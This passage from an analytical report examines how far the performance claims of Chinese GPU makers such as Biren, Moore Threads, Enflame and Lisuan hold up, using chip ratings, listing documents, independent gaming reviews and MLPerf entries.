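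The press muddled even Biren's figures. Mujtaba's *Birentech Details China's Most Powerful GPU, The Biren BR100* gives the memory bandwidth as 2.3 TB/s in the text and 1.64 TB/s in the table. The larger number is the chip's total external bandwidth: 1.64 TB/s to memory, 0.51 TB/s to other chips and 0.13 TB/s to the server. Only the memory bandwidth counts for decode, so an analyst who used 2.3 TB/s would overstate the chip's decode speed by 40%.

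### Biren's 2.6 times an A100

*壁仞 BR100 GPGPU* (Hong and Xu, 2022), a slide presentation from the annual chip design conference Hot Chips, contains enough detail to recalculate Biren's rating of 1,024 TFLOPS for the BR100. The chip has 512 matrix units, each of which performs 1,024 multiplications and about as many additions per clock cycle. At 1 GHz, the clock speed assumed in SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, that comes to 1,049 TFLOPS. Biren's rating is about 2% lower, so the company did not inflate it.

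The slides also list 256 TFLOPS at FP32, but this figure too depends on the matrix units. Chips and Cheese calculated about 16 TFLOPS for the ordinary cores, less than a Radeon 6900 XT gaming card offers. A program that cannot use the matrix units is therefore limited to about a sixteenth of the listed peak. The chip does not support FP64, which rules out some scientific work.

For speed on real models, Biren showed a bar chart with the A100 set to 1:

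| Model | Use | BR100 relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Image recognition | 2.5 |
| BERT-Large | Language understanding | 2.8 |
| Tacotron 2 | Speech synthesis | 2.7 |
| YOLO v5 | Object detection | 2.4 |
| Transformer | Language | 2.6 |
| Average | | 2.6 |

The average is the arithmetic mean of the five ratios. The geometric mean, which benchmark designers usually prefer for ratios, also rounds to 2.6. The choice of models probably affected the result, because models the size of BERT-Large, which has only about 340 million parameters, suit a chip with high arithmetic throughput and a large cache. A task limited by main memory bandwidth, such as decode with a large language model, would have given a very different result, because the BR100 has only 82% of the A100's bandwidth.

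The chart's title gives throughput as the measure, but the slide omits the batch size, the number format, the software versions and the number of chips. The Next Platform presumed that the results were for training. The publication lists two FP16 ratings for the A100, 312 TFLOPS dense and 624 sparse. The BR100's rating is 3.3 times the dense figure and 1.6 times the sparse one.

Against the dense rating, a speedup of 2.6 means that the BR100 achieved a share of its peak performance about 79% as large as the A100 did. That shortfall is believable for a new chip with young software. To Biren's credit, it also published a smaller speedup than the ratings alone would have given it.

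However, the A100 was easier to beat than Nvidia's newest chip, the H100. Nvidia had announced the H100 a few months earlier, with almost the same 16-bit rating as the BR100 and twice the BR100's bandwidth. Outsiders also could not easily check the chart. Notebookcheck's *New Chinese Biren BR100 GPGPU apparently beats Nvidia's Ampere A100* expected Biren to sell only to business customers in China, and warned that comparisons with Nvidia's cards might not be possible. Biren did run MLPerf on the smaller BR104.

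### Export limits and the eighth link

US export rules of October 2022 soon affected what Biren could sell. The rules covered chips that exceeded both 600 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips and either 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits. The BR100 exceeded both limits. Its arithmetic ratings were more than three times the threshold, and its eight links and server connection totaled 640 GB/s.

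A chip had to fall below only one of the two thresholds to avoid the export controls. Biren would have had to lower the clock by about 70% to meet the arithmetic limit, but could meet the connection limit by cutting bandwidth less than 10%. SemiAnalysis reported that Biren updated its website to show seven links instead of eight, which reduced the total bandwidth to 576 GB/s and left the 1,024 TFLOPS figure unchanged.

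With seven links instead of eight, each chip in an eight-chip server can still connect directly to the other seven. The cut would have affected traffic between servers, because Biren had planned to use the eight links for that as well. It might have had no effect on a model that fits in one server, but it could have mattered a good deal for training across hundreds of servers. Neither the rating nor the five-model chart would show that effect.

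The BR104 contains one of the BR100's two dies. It exceeded the arithmetic limit, but its connections totaled at most 384 GB/s, well under the bandwidth limit. SemiAnalysis argued that the US should restrict it anyway, because a packaging firm could take BR104s apart and build BR100s from them. SemiAnalysis also said that US officials had no way to check whether Biren had disabled the eighth link.

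Both chips also relied on a 7-nanometre process at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and SemiAnalysis wrote that no factory in China could yet make an AI chip this advanced. Bloomberg had reported both that TSMC would keep supplying Biren and that it would stop, each time from a single source. SemiAnalysis called the report of continued supply false. In October 2023 the US dropped the connection threshold, so removing a link no longer helped a chip avoid export controls. A BR100 rating in a table of Chinese chips therefore describes what Biren designed in 2022, and is weak evidence of what a customer could buy later.

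### The S5000's three baselines

Moore Threads compares the S5000 with "leading international flagship products" throughout its product page, without naming any. The main claims are:

- over 74% of the flagship's performance in training image and language models
- 64% to 79% in generating video from text
- 2.5 times in prefill, with prompts of 16,000 tokens
- 1.7 times in SPONGE, a program that simulates the movement of molecules
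- 8.1 times in DSDP, a program for molecular docking, which predicts how a drug molecule fits into a protein

The three baselines in the page's footnote match the H100, H20 and A100. The H100's peak 16-bit speed is nearly seven times the H20's, so the choice of baseline matters more than the claimed percentage. The table below restates three of the claims as percentages of an H100's speed, assuming that all the Nvidia chips reach the same fraction of their peak 16-bit speeds.

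| Claim | If the baseline is the H100 | If it is the A100 | If it is the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, over 74% | 74% | 23% | 11% |
| Video generation, 64% to 79% | 64% to 79% | 20% to 25% | 10% to 12% |
| Prefill, 2.5 times | 250% | 79% | 37% |

The wording of the claims is the same whichever chip is meant, but arithmetic can rule out some of the cells.

Moore Threads also advertises a model FLOPs utilization above 60% when training one language model. With a BF16 peak of 500 TFLOPS, that would be about 300 TFLOPS per card. If 300 is 74% of what the baseline delivered, the baseline delivered about 405 TFLOPS. Neither the A100, which peaks at 312, nor the H20 could reach that. For an H100, it is 41% of the peak, which is ordinary. So the baseline for the training claim is most likely the H100, and the claim is respectable if true.

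The same calculation supports the inferred 500 TFLOPS. If the S5000's BF16 peak were 1,000, the H100 would have had to run at 82% of its peak, which is implausibly high for training. This tests only consistency, because Moore Threads supplied every number on the Chinese side. The 74% figure also covers an unstated set of models, while the 60% figure covers only one.

The prefill claim cannot sensibly refer to the H100, because even an S5000 running at its full peak would be 2.5 times as fast only if the H100 reached 20% of its own. The H20 is a much more plausible baseline. The S5000's rated peak is 3.4 times as high, so a 2.5-fold lead would mean that it used its peak about 74% as efficiently as the H20 did. The A100 is also possible, especially if the S5000 ran in FP8, a format that the A100 lacks. However, FP8 would also double the H100's peak. Judging by these peaks, the S5000 would have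 a little under 40% of the H100's prefill speed whether the baseline was the H20 or the A100.

The docking claim is the hardest to interpret. The S5000 has less bandwidth than any of the three baselines and is at most 3.4 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so neither bandwidth nor 16-bit speed explains a factor of 8.1. Moore Threads lists the result under a heading about FP64. The H100 is rated at about 34 TFLOPS for ordinary FP64 arithmetic and the H20 at about 1, so an eightfold lead over an H20 in FP64 would be unremarkable. If the baseline was an H100, better-tuned code on the S5000 is a likelier explanation than faster hardware. Either way, the result doesn't help predict how fast the card runs a language model.

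The H20 is a reasonable chip to compare with, though calling it a flagship is an exaggeration. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an H100 wants to know whether the S5000 beats what it can get. Readers elsewhere tend to have other chips in mind. Caixin Global's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast-Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025), for example, compared the S5000 with the A100 and H100. Moore Threads could prevent most of the confusion by naming the comparison chip beside each result.

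### Answers to the Shanghai exchange

Companies applying to list in Shanghai have to answer written questions from the exchange. In February 2026 the exchange asked Enflame to compare itself with foreign and Chinese rivals on performance, among other things, and to analyse how far it was behind the foreign leaders. Enflame's published reply, *审核问询函之回复报告* (2026), has a table of eight technical measures, including power, dense FP16 rating, memory bandwidth and link speed.

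The table lists four Nvidia chips and two AMD chips, using information from their makers' websites. It gives Enflame's own chips one phrase each, describing the S60 as at a leading level among Chinese inference cards and the L600 as at a leading level among Chinese cards for both training and inference. Chinese listing rules let companies withhold commercial secrets, so the exchange may have seen figures that investors did not.

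The table contains no Chinese rivals. Enflame compares itself with Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX in a separate table, which covers products, software, revenue and customers but not speed. According to its software column, Moore Threads and MetaX make their software compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, while Enflame has built its own platform instead.

Enflame looks good on one of the eight measures, which is whether a chip supports a fully connected "supernode", a system in which fast links join dozens of chips. All six foreign chips get a "no", while Enflame offers supernodes of 32 and 64 chips. The same reply describes Nvidia's NVL72, which joins 72 chips, but the table leaves out the newer Nvidia chips used in that system because it covers foreign products in common use in China.

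MetaX (2026) also says the overall performance of its products is at a leading level in China. The phrase does not mean first place, so both companies can use it and no test could prove either wrong.

Enflame is much more specific about its weaknesses:

- Its chips and those of other Chinese companies fall short of the best chips that foreign leaders sell outside China, both in computing power for a given chip area and in energy efficiency. Enflame blames the manufacturing processes and packaging that Chinese companies can obtain.
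- Foreign chips still dominate the initial training of models with a trillion parameters. Enflame and its customers have used its newest cards to train several models from Alibaba's Qwen family and small and medium-sized versions of Tencent's Hunyuan.
- Nvidia's software supports more than 4,000 models and has over 4 million developers. Enflame has adapted nearly 1,000 models.
- Nvidia can supply a whole system, including processors and network equipment. For its supernodes, Enflame depends on major customers for core technology in networking and deployment.

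These admissions are more useful than the claim of leadership, because a company seeking investors has little reason to exaggerate them. They also narrow the claim of a "leading level", which is relative to other Chinese cards.

Moore Threads made similar admissions when it listed. Webull's *Moore Thread Science and Technology Innovation Board IPO "Inquired" to raise 8 billion yuan*, a summary of Moore Threads' application, reports that the company still needed to improve its products' performance compared with Nvidia's and AMD's. It also describes the S80's FP32 performance as close to that of Nvidia's RTX 3060, which is a modest claim because the S80's rated FP32 performance is 13% higher.

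CITIC Securities' *发行保荐书* (2025), the letter in which the investment bank recommended Moore Threads for listing, warns that the company could lose ground if it fails to narrow the gap with foreign leaders in performance and software. The most favourable comparison is in a paragraph on patent risk, where the bank writes that several of the company's products, which it doesn't name there, perform as well as mainstream international products of the same type.

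CITIC Securities also sponsored Enflame. In its letter for Moore Threads, the bank argues that GPUs are the best all-round choice for AI, although they use more electricity than chips tailored to one kind of work. In a reply that the bank also backed, Enflame argues that tailored chips like its own are cheaper and more efficient for inference. The two positions are only just compatible. Both are arguments for a type of chip, and neither depends on a measurement of the company's own product.

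### Performance per watt

Efficiency claims are even harder to check because they need two reliable numbers, performance and power, instead of one. Enflame claims that its architecture can be more energy-efficient than conventional GPUs in AI work, but gives no power figures for the S60 or L600. MetaX describes the C500's efficiency as "relatively high". Moore Threads promises that the liquid-cooled S5000 will lower a data centre's power usage effectiveness. That measure is the building's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computers, so it reflects the cooling rather than how much work the chip does per watt.

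Where a vendor does publish a power figure, it is normally a limit. The BR100's 550 watts is its maximum thermal design power, the heat that the cooling system has to be able to remove. Dividing the ratings by these limits gives a rough comparison:

| Chip | Power limit | 16-bit TFLOPS per watt | Memory bandwidth per watt (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biren BR100 | 550 W | 1.86 | 3.0 |
| Biren BR104 | 300 W | 1.71 | 2.7 |
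| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1.41 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 0.78 | 5.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 400 W | 0.37 | 10.0 |
| MetaX C500 | 350 W | 0.37 (doubtful) | 5.1 |
| Moore Threads S4000 | 450 W | 0.22 | 1.7 |

The BR100 has the highest rated arithmetic performance per watt in the table, ahead of an H100 made with a newer process. Its low clock may be part of the reason. If Biren's measured average speedup of 2.6 times over the A100 is used instead of the ratings, the BR100's per-watt advantage over that chip falls from 2.4 times to 1.9. The ranking is very different for decode, which depends on bandwidth. The BR100 has only 60% of the A100's bandwidth per watt, while the H20 has twice the A100's.

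The chips' power limits are a weak basis for estimating electricity costs. A chip waiting for memory usually draws less than its limit, and the limit excludes the server's processors, network cards and fans. A reliable efficiency figure would require measuring power during a named task, and none of these vendors' claims is based on such a measurement.

### Convention and liability

In the vendors' defense, the whole industry describes its chips by rated peak performance. Nvidia and AMD publish these figures too, and buyers expect them. Where the Chinese ratings can be recalculated from the chip's design, as for the S80 and BR100, the published figure is slightly lower than the calculated one. The companies also publish some unflattering results. If Moore Threads' baseline is the H100, the company is advertising a card that trains models a quarter slower than the H100.

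They also argue that listing documents carry legal liability. CITIC Securities undertakes to compensate investors for losses if documents it prepared for the Moore Threads listing contain false statements, misleading statements or major omissions. The directors in MetaX's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026) accept individual and joint liability for its accuracy, though the half-year accounts are unaudited. Conference slides carry much less risk for the company. Hong and Xu's slides are provided "as is", with a warning against basing business decisions solely on them.

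Liability makes outright fabrication less likely, but it does not mean that a regulator has tested the chips. Enflame's draft prospectus (2026) and MetaX's draft prospectus (2025) both open with a notice that neither China's securities regulator nor the exchange guarantees their accuracy, and the Hong Kong exchange disclaims responsibility in Biren's prospectus (2025). The sponsor of a listing does make its own checks. Enflame's sponsor's checks included interviewing managers and engineers, visiting Tencent and inspecting records of where Enflame's cards were in use. These checks are good evidence of sales and deployment, but not of speed.

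Liability may also encourage vagueness, since a company can be sued more easily over a wrong number than over a claim of "leading level". It leads to clearer disclosure where performance affects the accounts. In 2023 Enflame wrote down about 126 million yuan of its second-generation products, although their rated peaks had not changed. When the exchange later asked why, Enflame explained that it had designed them mainly for older kinds of AI model, and that they lacked the computing density, memory capacity and software compatibility to run large language models efficiently.

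## Independent reviews of the gaming cards

Only two of the six startups, Moore Threads and Lisuan, sell gaming cards. Reviewers have bought these cards and tested them without the vendors' involvement, so their results are the most independent evidence on any of the six companies' products. The cards perform far worse in games than their ratings suggest, but a card can be slow at graphics for reasons that hardly matter in AI.

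### How reviewers get and test the cards

A reviewer installs the card in an ordinary PC, runs a fixed scene from a commercial game and records how many frames (images) the card draws per second (FPS). The reviewer then repeats the test with an Nvidia or AMD card. The processor, game and settings stay the same, so any difference comes from the card and its driver, the software the PC uses to control it. The reviewer, rather than the vendor, chooses the games and the competing cards, and anyone with the same parts can repeat the test.

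Buying a Chinese card is often the hard part of reviewing it. In 2023 the Russian hardware site iXBT had to use an intermediary in China to get two Moore Threads cards, the MTT S80 and the MTT S70. Zuhair's *Moore Threads Launches Cut-Down MTT S70 GPU* lists the S70, a cut-down version of the S80, at 11.2 TFLOPS with 7 GB of memory. The S70 arrived in a retail box, but the S80 was no longer sold separately, so iXBT bought a complete Chinese PC and removed the card. The S80 cost about 3,000 yuan at the time, but its price had fallen to about 1,200 yuan by October 2023, when iXBT published its first review.

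Some early reviews were less independent. Expreview and other Chinese publications tested the S80 in late 2022, and Moore Threads had sent out boards for review, according to Dow's *Testing the elusive MTT S80*. A publication that depends on a vendor for samples has a reason to be less critical, and the vendor can pick a good sample. The later tests from South Korea, Japan, Germany, Russia and Poland therefore deserve more weight.

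Few of the cards are in outside hands so far. Technical City's *Moore Threads MTT S80 vs Moore Threads MTT S70* lists scores from PassMark, a popular benchmark program, based on eight samples of the S80 and two of the S70.

### The S80 in September 2026

The most recent test of the S80 is also from iXBT. Воробьев (2026), in *Обновленный обзор китайских видеоускорителей Moore Threads MTT S80 и S70*, retested both cards for the third and last time, on drivers from September 2026. Almost nothing had changed in a year. The cards still lacked proper DirectX 12 support and supported nearly the same list of Western games, and Moore Threads still did not sell them outside China.

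Games use DirectX, Microsoft's standard set of commands, to send drawing instructions to a graphics card. Microsoft released version 9 in 2002, version 11 in 2009 and version 12 in 2015. Many new big-budget games require version 12, so a card without proper support for it may run them badly or not at all.

Воробьев's *Обзор китайского видеоускорителя Lisuan LX 7G100 (12 ГБ)* (2026), an August review of a rival card, rates the Moore Threads MTT S80 as no faster than Nvidia's GeForce GTX 1650. The GTX 1650 is a budget card from 2019 rated at about 3 TFLOPS, compared with 14.4 TFLOPS for the S80. The headline of PurePC's Polish review, *Test chińskiej karty graficznej Moore Threads MTT S80* (2026), says that the reviewer expected little and got even less.

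### Earlier tests of the S80

The card barely worked in its first tests outside China, in early 2023. The collector Löschzwerg noticed that the chip was rarely busy, which Tom's Hardware took as a sign of poor drivers. Tessellation, a technique that splits surfaces into finer triangles, crashed several programs.

Club386's *Chinese MTT S80 graphics card tested on ten games showing lacklustre performance* reports tests of the Moore Threads card by BullsLab, a South Korean YouTube channel. All ten games used DirectX 9 because games using newer versions would not run, although Moore Threads advertised support for DirectX 11. BullsLab mainly compared the S80, a 250-watt card, with Nvidia's GT 1030, a 30-watt card for basic PCs with one-eighth of the memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moore Threads MTT S80 GPU Lags Behind GT 1030*, the S80 was often half as fast as the GT 1030 and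 did well in only one or two games.

Later in 2023 the Japanese site PC Watch obtained a sample. By then some DirectX 11 games worked, but several others would not start, mostly those that used DirectX 12 or Vulkan, a rival set of graphics commands. TweakTown's *Moore Threads MTT S80 benchmarked, less than GeForce GTX 1050 Ti performance* gives these average frame rates:

| Game | MTT S80 | GTX 1050 Ti | S80 relative to GTX 1050 Ti |
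|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Six Siege | 35.0 FPS | 165.5 FPS | 21% |
| Apex Legends | 29.9 FPS | 108.9 FPS | 27% |

PC Watch also found that the S80 averaged 142 watts in games, little more than half its 255-watt limit. Power use that far below the limit usually means a bottleneck is leaving the chip partly idle. Memory is unlikely to be the bottleneck, because the S80 can move about 448 GB/s, four times as much as the GTX 1050 Ti. The driver is more likely, because it runs on the PC's main processor and has to prepare each frame before the card can draw it.

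In 2024 the German site ComputerBase tested the S80 and the S30, Moore Threads' entry-level card, in games that included Baldur's Gate 3, Counter-Strike 2 and Anno 1800. *Chinese MTT S80 at Ryzen 7 5700G iGPU level* reports that the S80 performed at the level of the graphics unit built into AMD's Ryzen 7 5700G, a processor from 2021. This is a poor result for the S80, because that graphics unit is small and shares the PC's ordinary memory.

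### Frames per rated TFLOPS

A comparison with a known rival shows how little a rating says about frame rates. The calculation needs the two cards' relative speed and their ratings:

relative frames per rated TFLOPS = relative speed × (rival's rating ÷ card's rating)

The GT 1030 has a rating of about 1.1 TFLOPS. If the S80 was half as fast, it gave 0.5 × (1.1 ÷ 14.4), or about 4%, as many frames per rated TFLOPS. The same calculation for the other tests gives:

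| Test | Rival | Rival's rating (TFLOPS) | S80's speed relative to rival | S80's frames per rated TFLOPS relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BullsLab, 2023 | GT 1030 | 1.1 | often 50% | 4% |
| PC Watch, 2023 | GTX 1050 Ti | 2.1 | 21% and 27% | 3% and 4% |
| ComputerBase, 2024 | Ryzen 7 5700G graphics | 2.0 | about 100% | 14% |
| iXBT, 2026 | GTX 1650 | 3.0 | 100% at best | 21% at best |

The two tests from 2023 agree closely, even though they used different games, different competing cards and different versions of DirectX. The rise since then is probably real, but the table doesn't show its exact size, because each tester chose different games and the last row is only an upper limit.

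Ratings predict relative performance better when the cards share a chip and a driver. The S80 and S70 use the same GPU, with fewer units enabled in the S70. The S80's rating is 29% higher, and its PassMark score in Technical City's comparison is 24% higher. With so few samples the match could be luck, but one would expect a close match because most of the factors that separate a rating from a frame rate affect both cards and so cancel out.

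### What new drivers changed

Moore Threads has published many driver updates, often with large percentages attached. The company announced a 40% gain in games for a driver of September 2023. For one in early 2025 its notes give gains by game, as TechPowerUp reports:

- over 40% in Infinity Nikki
- over 50% in Death Stranding
- over 120% in A Plague Tale: Requiem

Moore Threads measured these gains itself before releasing the driver, and TechPowerUp hoped that independent sites would repeat the tests. The company also gave the percentages without baseline frame rates. A gain of 120% could take a game from 10 FPS to 22, which is still too slow to play comfortably. The gains from different announcements can't be multiplied together to get a total, because each announcement covers different games.

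An even larger claim dates from February 2024, when btarunr reported in *Moore Threads S80 and S70 GPUs Get 100% Performance Boost* that the performance of both cards had doubled. T0@st's *Moore Threads MTT S80 dGPU Struggles to Keep Up* mentions the same doubling but mainly reports that the S80 was struggling against AMD's integrated graphics. Both can be true if the S80 was very slow to begin with.

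The best outside measurement of driver gains comes from Geeks3D, which makes the graphics stress test FurMark. The site's author had owned an S80 for about a year. Geeks3D's *Moore Threads MTT S80 Graphics Card Tested (3DMark, FurMark)* (2024) gives the full test set-up, including an Intel Core i5-11600K processor and Windows 10. The test uses OpenGL, an older set of graphics commands.

| Driver | Published | FurMark score at 1080p | Frame rate |
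|---|---|---|---|
| 270.80 | 2024 | 1,506 | 25 FPS |
| 270.90 | October 2024 | 2,261 | 37 FPS |
| 290.100 | February 2025 | 3,910 | 65 FPS |

Geeks3D puts the second gain at 100%, but it is 73% by the site's own scores. Overall, the card became 2.6 times as fast on the same hardware, although the last result also used a newer version of FurMark. Geeks3D attributes the second gain partly to Moore Threads removing loops from the driver that had reduced performance, so the earlier scores reflected the driver's limits more than the chip's.

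FurMark repeatedly draws one furry object, so fixing a single driver bottleneck can raise its score sharply, whereas a game uses many more of a card's functions. Geeks3D also found that the card drew 116 watts when idle because its clock never dropped below 1.8 GHz.

The FurMark results show that the S80's supporters were partly right to expect it to get faster over time, as Intel's first gaming cards did. But iXBT's latest retest suggests that the improvement has largely stopped, with the S80 still far slower than the RTX 3060, which is rated as the slower card. It is impossible to tell from reviews alone whether the chip has limits that no driver can remove or Moore Threads has stopped putting much effort into a card from 2022.

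### Lisuan's LX 7G100

Lisuan's LX 7G100 is now the fastest gaming card from a Chinese company, but it also fell short of its maker's claims in independent testing. Lisuan promoted it as a rival to Nvidia's RTX 4060. The first Chinese reviewer to test it at length, 潮玩客, found it far slower than that card, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's new homegrown gaming GPU flops in performance and price*. It cost about $485, roughly the same as the cheapest 16 GB version of the much faster RTX 5060 Ti.

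Two German sites followed in September 2026. For ComputerBase, Andermahr, in *Lisuan Extreme LX7G100 Founders Edition im Test*, used a card that readers had helped to import. The test covers 23 recent games, with a GTX 1060 from 2016 for comparison, and has a chapter on errors and crashes. PC Games Hardware tested the card beside both older and newer rivals. HardverFokusz.hu's *Tesztelték a kínai Lisuan Tech LX 7G100 kártyáját* (2026) gives most of the resulting ratios, and TweakTown's *China's Lisuan LX 7G100 packs 24.6 TFLOPS* (2026) adds the one for the RTX 5060:

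| Rival | Rival's rating (TFLOPS) | LX 7G100's speed relative to rival | LX 7G100's frames per rated TFLOPS relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GTX 1060 | 4.4 | 123% | 22% |
| AMD RX 580 | 6.2 | 105% | 26% |
| Nvidia RTX 2060 | 6.5 | 65% | 17% |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 | 12.7 | 50% | 26% |
| Nvidia RTX 4060 | 15.1 | under 45% | under 28% |
| Nvidia RTX 5060 | 19.2 | 33% | 26% |

WinFuture's *Lisuan LX 7G100* (2026) says the card is a third as fast as an RTX 4060, not an RTX 5060. That does not fit the other ratios, so WinFuture probably named the wrong card. Either way, the LX 7G100 performs like the RX 580, a mid-range card that was then nine years old. Liu (2026) makes the same comparison in *China's ultimate gaming GPU hits a performance wall*.

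Part of the gap comes from how Lisuan counts TFLOPS. WinFuture's specifications list 3,072 arithmetic units at 2 GHz with "dual issue", meaning each unit can start two instructions per cycle. The usual formula gives 12.3 TFLOPS, and dual issue doubles that to 24.6. But the second instruction must be of a suitable kind and not depend on the result of the first. Game code often lacks such pairs, so the unit starts only one instruction and half its rated throughput goes unused. Even if rated at 12.3 TFLOPS, the card would deliver only about half as many frames per TFLOPS as an RTX 3060.

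Nvidia's ratings have a similar weakness. The RTX 3060's rating is nearly twice the RTX 2060's, but by the German ratios the card is only about 1.3 times as fast. Games need both FP32 and integer calculations. In the RTX 30 and RTX 40 series, half of Nvidia's arithmetic units split their time between the two, and in the RTX 50 series all of them do. This is why the LX 7G100 compares worst with the RTX 2060.

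Testers disagree about how the card compares with the RTX 3060:

- Воробьев's August review calls the two comparable.
- A Chinese reviewer whose results Notebookcheck describes found two-thirds of the RTX 3060's average speed, with some games much closer.
- PC Games Hardware found half.

The choice of games probably explains the differences between the three results. A card with uneven drivers will be close to its rival in one game and far behind in the next, so the average depends on which games the reviewer picks. Newer drivers cannot explain the differences, because the lowest result is also the latest. None of the three results supports the comparison with the RTX 4060, which is faster than the RTX 3060. PurePC's *Test chińskiej karty graficznej Lisuan LX 7G100* (2026), published on 3 December, compares the card with older and weaker models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

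The LX 7G100 is clearly ahead of the S80 in game compatibility. WinFuture reports that Cyberpunk 2077 and Baldur's Gate 3 run mostly without errors, and that Lisuan regularly releases drivers with Microsoft's WHQL certification, which is rare for a Chinese graphics company. Some games still crash, and Doom: The Dark Ages will not start because it requires ray tracing, a way of simulating light that the card has no circuits for.

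The LX 7G100 can also perform poorly in older games. TweakTown reports that in a test with a Chinese-made processor, it ran GTA V at 12.1 FPS and Rocket League at 33.7 FPS, though both games are more than ten years old. The processor may be partly responsible, but TweakTown advises sticking to games that use DirectX 12 or similar. Lisuan seems to have worked on newer graphics APIs first, whereas the S80 started with DirectX 9 and still struggles with DirectX 12.

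The LX 7G100 also uses a lot of power for its speed. WinFuture reports up to 199 watts under load and 59 watts at idle. Nvidia's limit for the RTX 4060 is 115 watts, and the LX 7G100 delivers roughly a quarter as many frames per watt.

### Moore Threads' claims for Lushan

Moore Threads plans to replace the S80 with a card code-named Lushan. In December 2025 the company claimed 15 times the gaming speed of its previous generation, 50 times the ray-tracing speed and 64 times the compute, but nobody outside the company has tested the card. Moore Threads is likely to show it at its developer conference in Beijing on 29 December 2026, judging by a poster described in TechPowerUp's *Moore Threads Claims Its Next GPU Will Break the Consumer VRAM Record*.

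How impressive the factor of 15 would be depends on which S80 result it multiplies. Fifteen times PC Watch's frame rates from 2023 would be 525 FPS in Rainbow Six Siege and about 450 in Apex Legends, or three to four times the speed of a GTX 1050 Ti, which a mid-range card can reach. But fifteen times the speed of a GTX 1650 would put Lushan among the fastest cards on sale. Moore Threads could also reach a large factor by picking games that the S80 runs especially badly.

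Moore Threads' claim of 64 times the S80's compute must refer to something other than FP32 performance, probably a shorter number format on matrix units. Sixty-four times the S80's FP32 rating would be about 920 TFLOPS, nearly nine times that of Nvidia's RTX 5090.

### Gaming results as evidence about AI

Besides doing arithmetic, a GPU drawing a frame has to work out which pixels each triangle covers, look up surface patterns called textures, and blend the results into the final image. Dedicated circuits, called fixed-function hardware, do most of these jobs, and having too few of any one type can delay the rest. The driver also has to translate the game's commands and compile its small drawing programs, often while the game is running.

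A weak game driver is poor evidence of weak AI software. AI models run through different software and spend most of their time on matrix multiplication and a limited number of other operations. An AI developer can also rewrite a slow kernel, whereas a reviewer has to run a game as it is. Moore Threads may even have let the S80's driver stagnate because its engineers were busy with AI products.

There are few compute tests of these cards. *How Promising Is China's First True Gaming Graphics Card?*, from thegeek.games, reports that early results in synthetic tests (programs written only to measure speed) put the LX 7G100 near the RTX 4060. One of these was Geekbench's OpenCL test, which runs general calculations instead of drawing frames. If the two cards were equally fast, the LX 7G100 would deliver about 61% as much performance per rated TFLOPS as the RTX 4060, compared with under 28% in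 the German game tests. The gap may reflect a difference between compute and graphics work, or the early scores may simply have been too high. They also included 3DMark, which measures graphics, and in later 3DMark runs the card only matched or trailed the RTX 3060.

Zuhair wrote in 2023 that the S80 was barely faster than the GT 1030 in both gaming and AI. That would be a very bad result for a chip with 128 matrix units, which the GT 1030 lacks. The claim dates from the same months as BullsLab's test, when Moore Threads' software was at its weakest, so it is of little use for judging the S80 today.

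Memory bandwidth gives a different ranking again. The LX 7G100 and the RTX 3060 both have 12 GB of memory, enough for a model with 8 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each. For a single user, reading those weights once per token would limit the LX 7G100, at 432 GB/s, to about 54 tokens per second and the RTX 3060, at 360 GB/s, to about 45. The LX 7G100 therefore has a 20% higher ceiling in decode, although it had half the RTX 3060's speed in PC Games Hardware's tests. Whether it gets close to that ceiling depends on its kernels, which game benchmarks can't test.

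The S80's gaming results are a poor guide to accelerator performance. If the S4000 fell as far short of its rating as the S80 does in games, it would reach 4% of its 100 TFLOPS, or 4 TFLOPS. But a tuned matrix multiplication on the S4000 reached more than half its rating. The LX 7G100 is an even worse guide to accelerators because it has no matrix units.

Good gaming results do not guarantee good AI performance. A game runs on one card, usually fits in its memory, and can restart after a crash with little loss. Training a large model also depends on the links between chips and on thousands of chips running for weeks without a fault, so a card that does well in every game could still be useless in a cluster.

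Game tests are better evidence of how reliable the vendors' claims are than of how well their accelerators perform. Moore Threads accurately compared the S80's rating with the RTX 3060's, but the comparison was almost useless to buyers for predicting frame rates. Lisuan went further and promoted its card as a rival to a specific Nvidia product, and buyers could show that it was not. Makers of data-centre chips publish both kinds of comparison, but very few outsiders can check them.

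## MLPerf and Chinese benchmark suites

Outsiders can rarely buy a data-centre chip to test, but its maker can enter it in MLPerf, a set of speed tests whose rules the maker doesn't control. Biren entered its BR104 in September 2022, and the chip beat Nvidia's A100 on both of the models it ran. No later entry by any of the six startups is known. Chinese organisations have built their own test suites but have published little about how fast the startups' chips are.

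### How MLPerf works

MLPerf's training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, and its inference tests measure how fast a system runs a trained model. For each test, MLCommons fixes the model, the data and the minimum accuracy.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* gives the accuracy targets for each model. ResNet-50, an image recognition model, labels 76.46% of the test images correctly when it runs in FP32. A submitter can use a shorter number format to go faster, but must keep 99% of that accuracy, or at least 75.7%. BERT-Large, which finds answers in a passage of text, has a 99% target and a 99.9% target. The 99.9% target is harder to meet with 8-bit numbers, so a chip may have to use 16-bit numbers, which halves its peak speed.

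A standard program sends the requests. In the offline scenario, it sends them all at the start and measures throughput. In the server scenario, they arrive at random times, and the system has to answer 99% of them within 15 milliseconds for ResNet-50 and 130 milliseconds for BERT-Large. Offline scores are normally higher because the chip can process large batches without a time limit on each request.

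Submitters also choose between two divisions. The closed division requires everyone to run the same model, while the open division allows a different or retrained one. According to an Nvidia director in *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel’s Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance* (Russell, 2022), the closed division also bans sparsity and pruning, which removes parts of a network that contribute little.

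The ban matters a great deal for chips that depend on sparsity, such as those from the startup Moffett AI, which entered the open division in 2022. The page for ByteDance's *ByteMLPerf Benchmark Tool* lists Moffett's S30 at 1,440 TFLOPS in BF16 with 32-fold sparsity. Without the skipped operations, that is 45 TFLOPS, less than half the S4000's rating.

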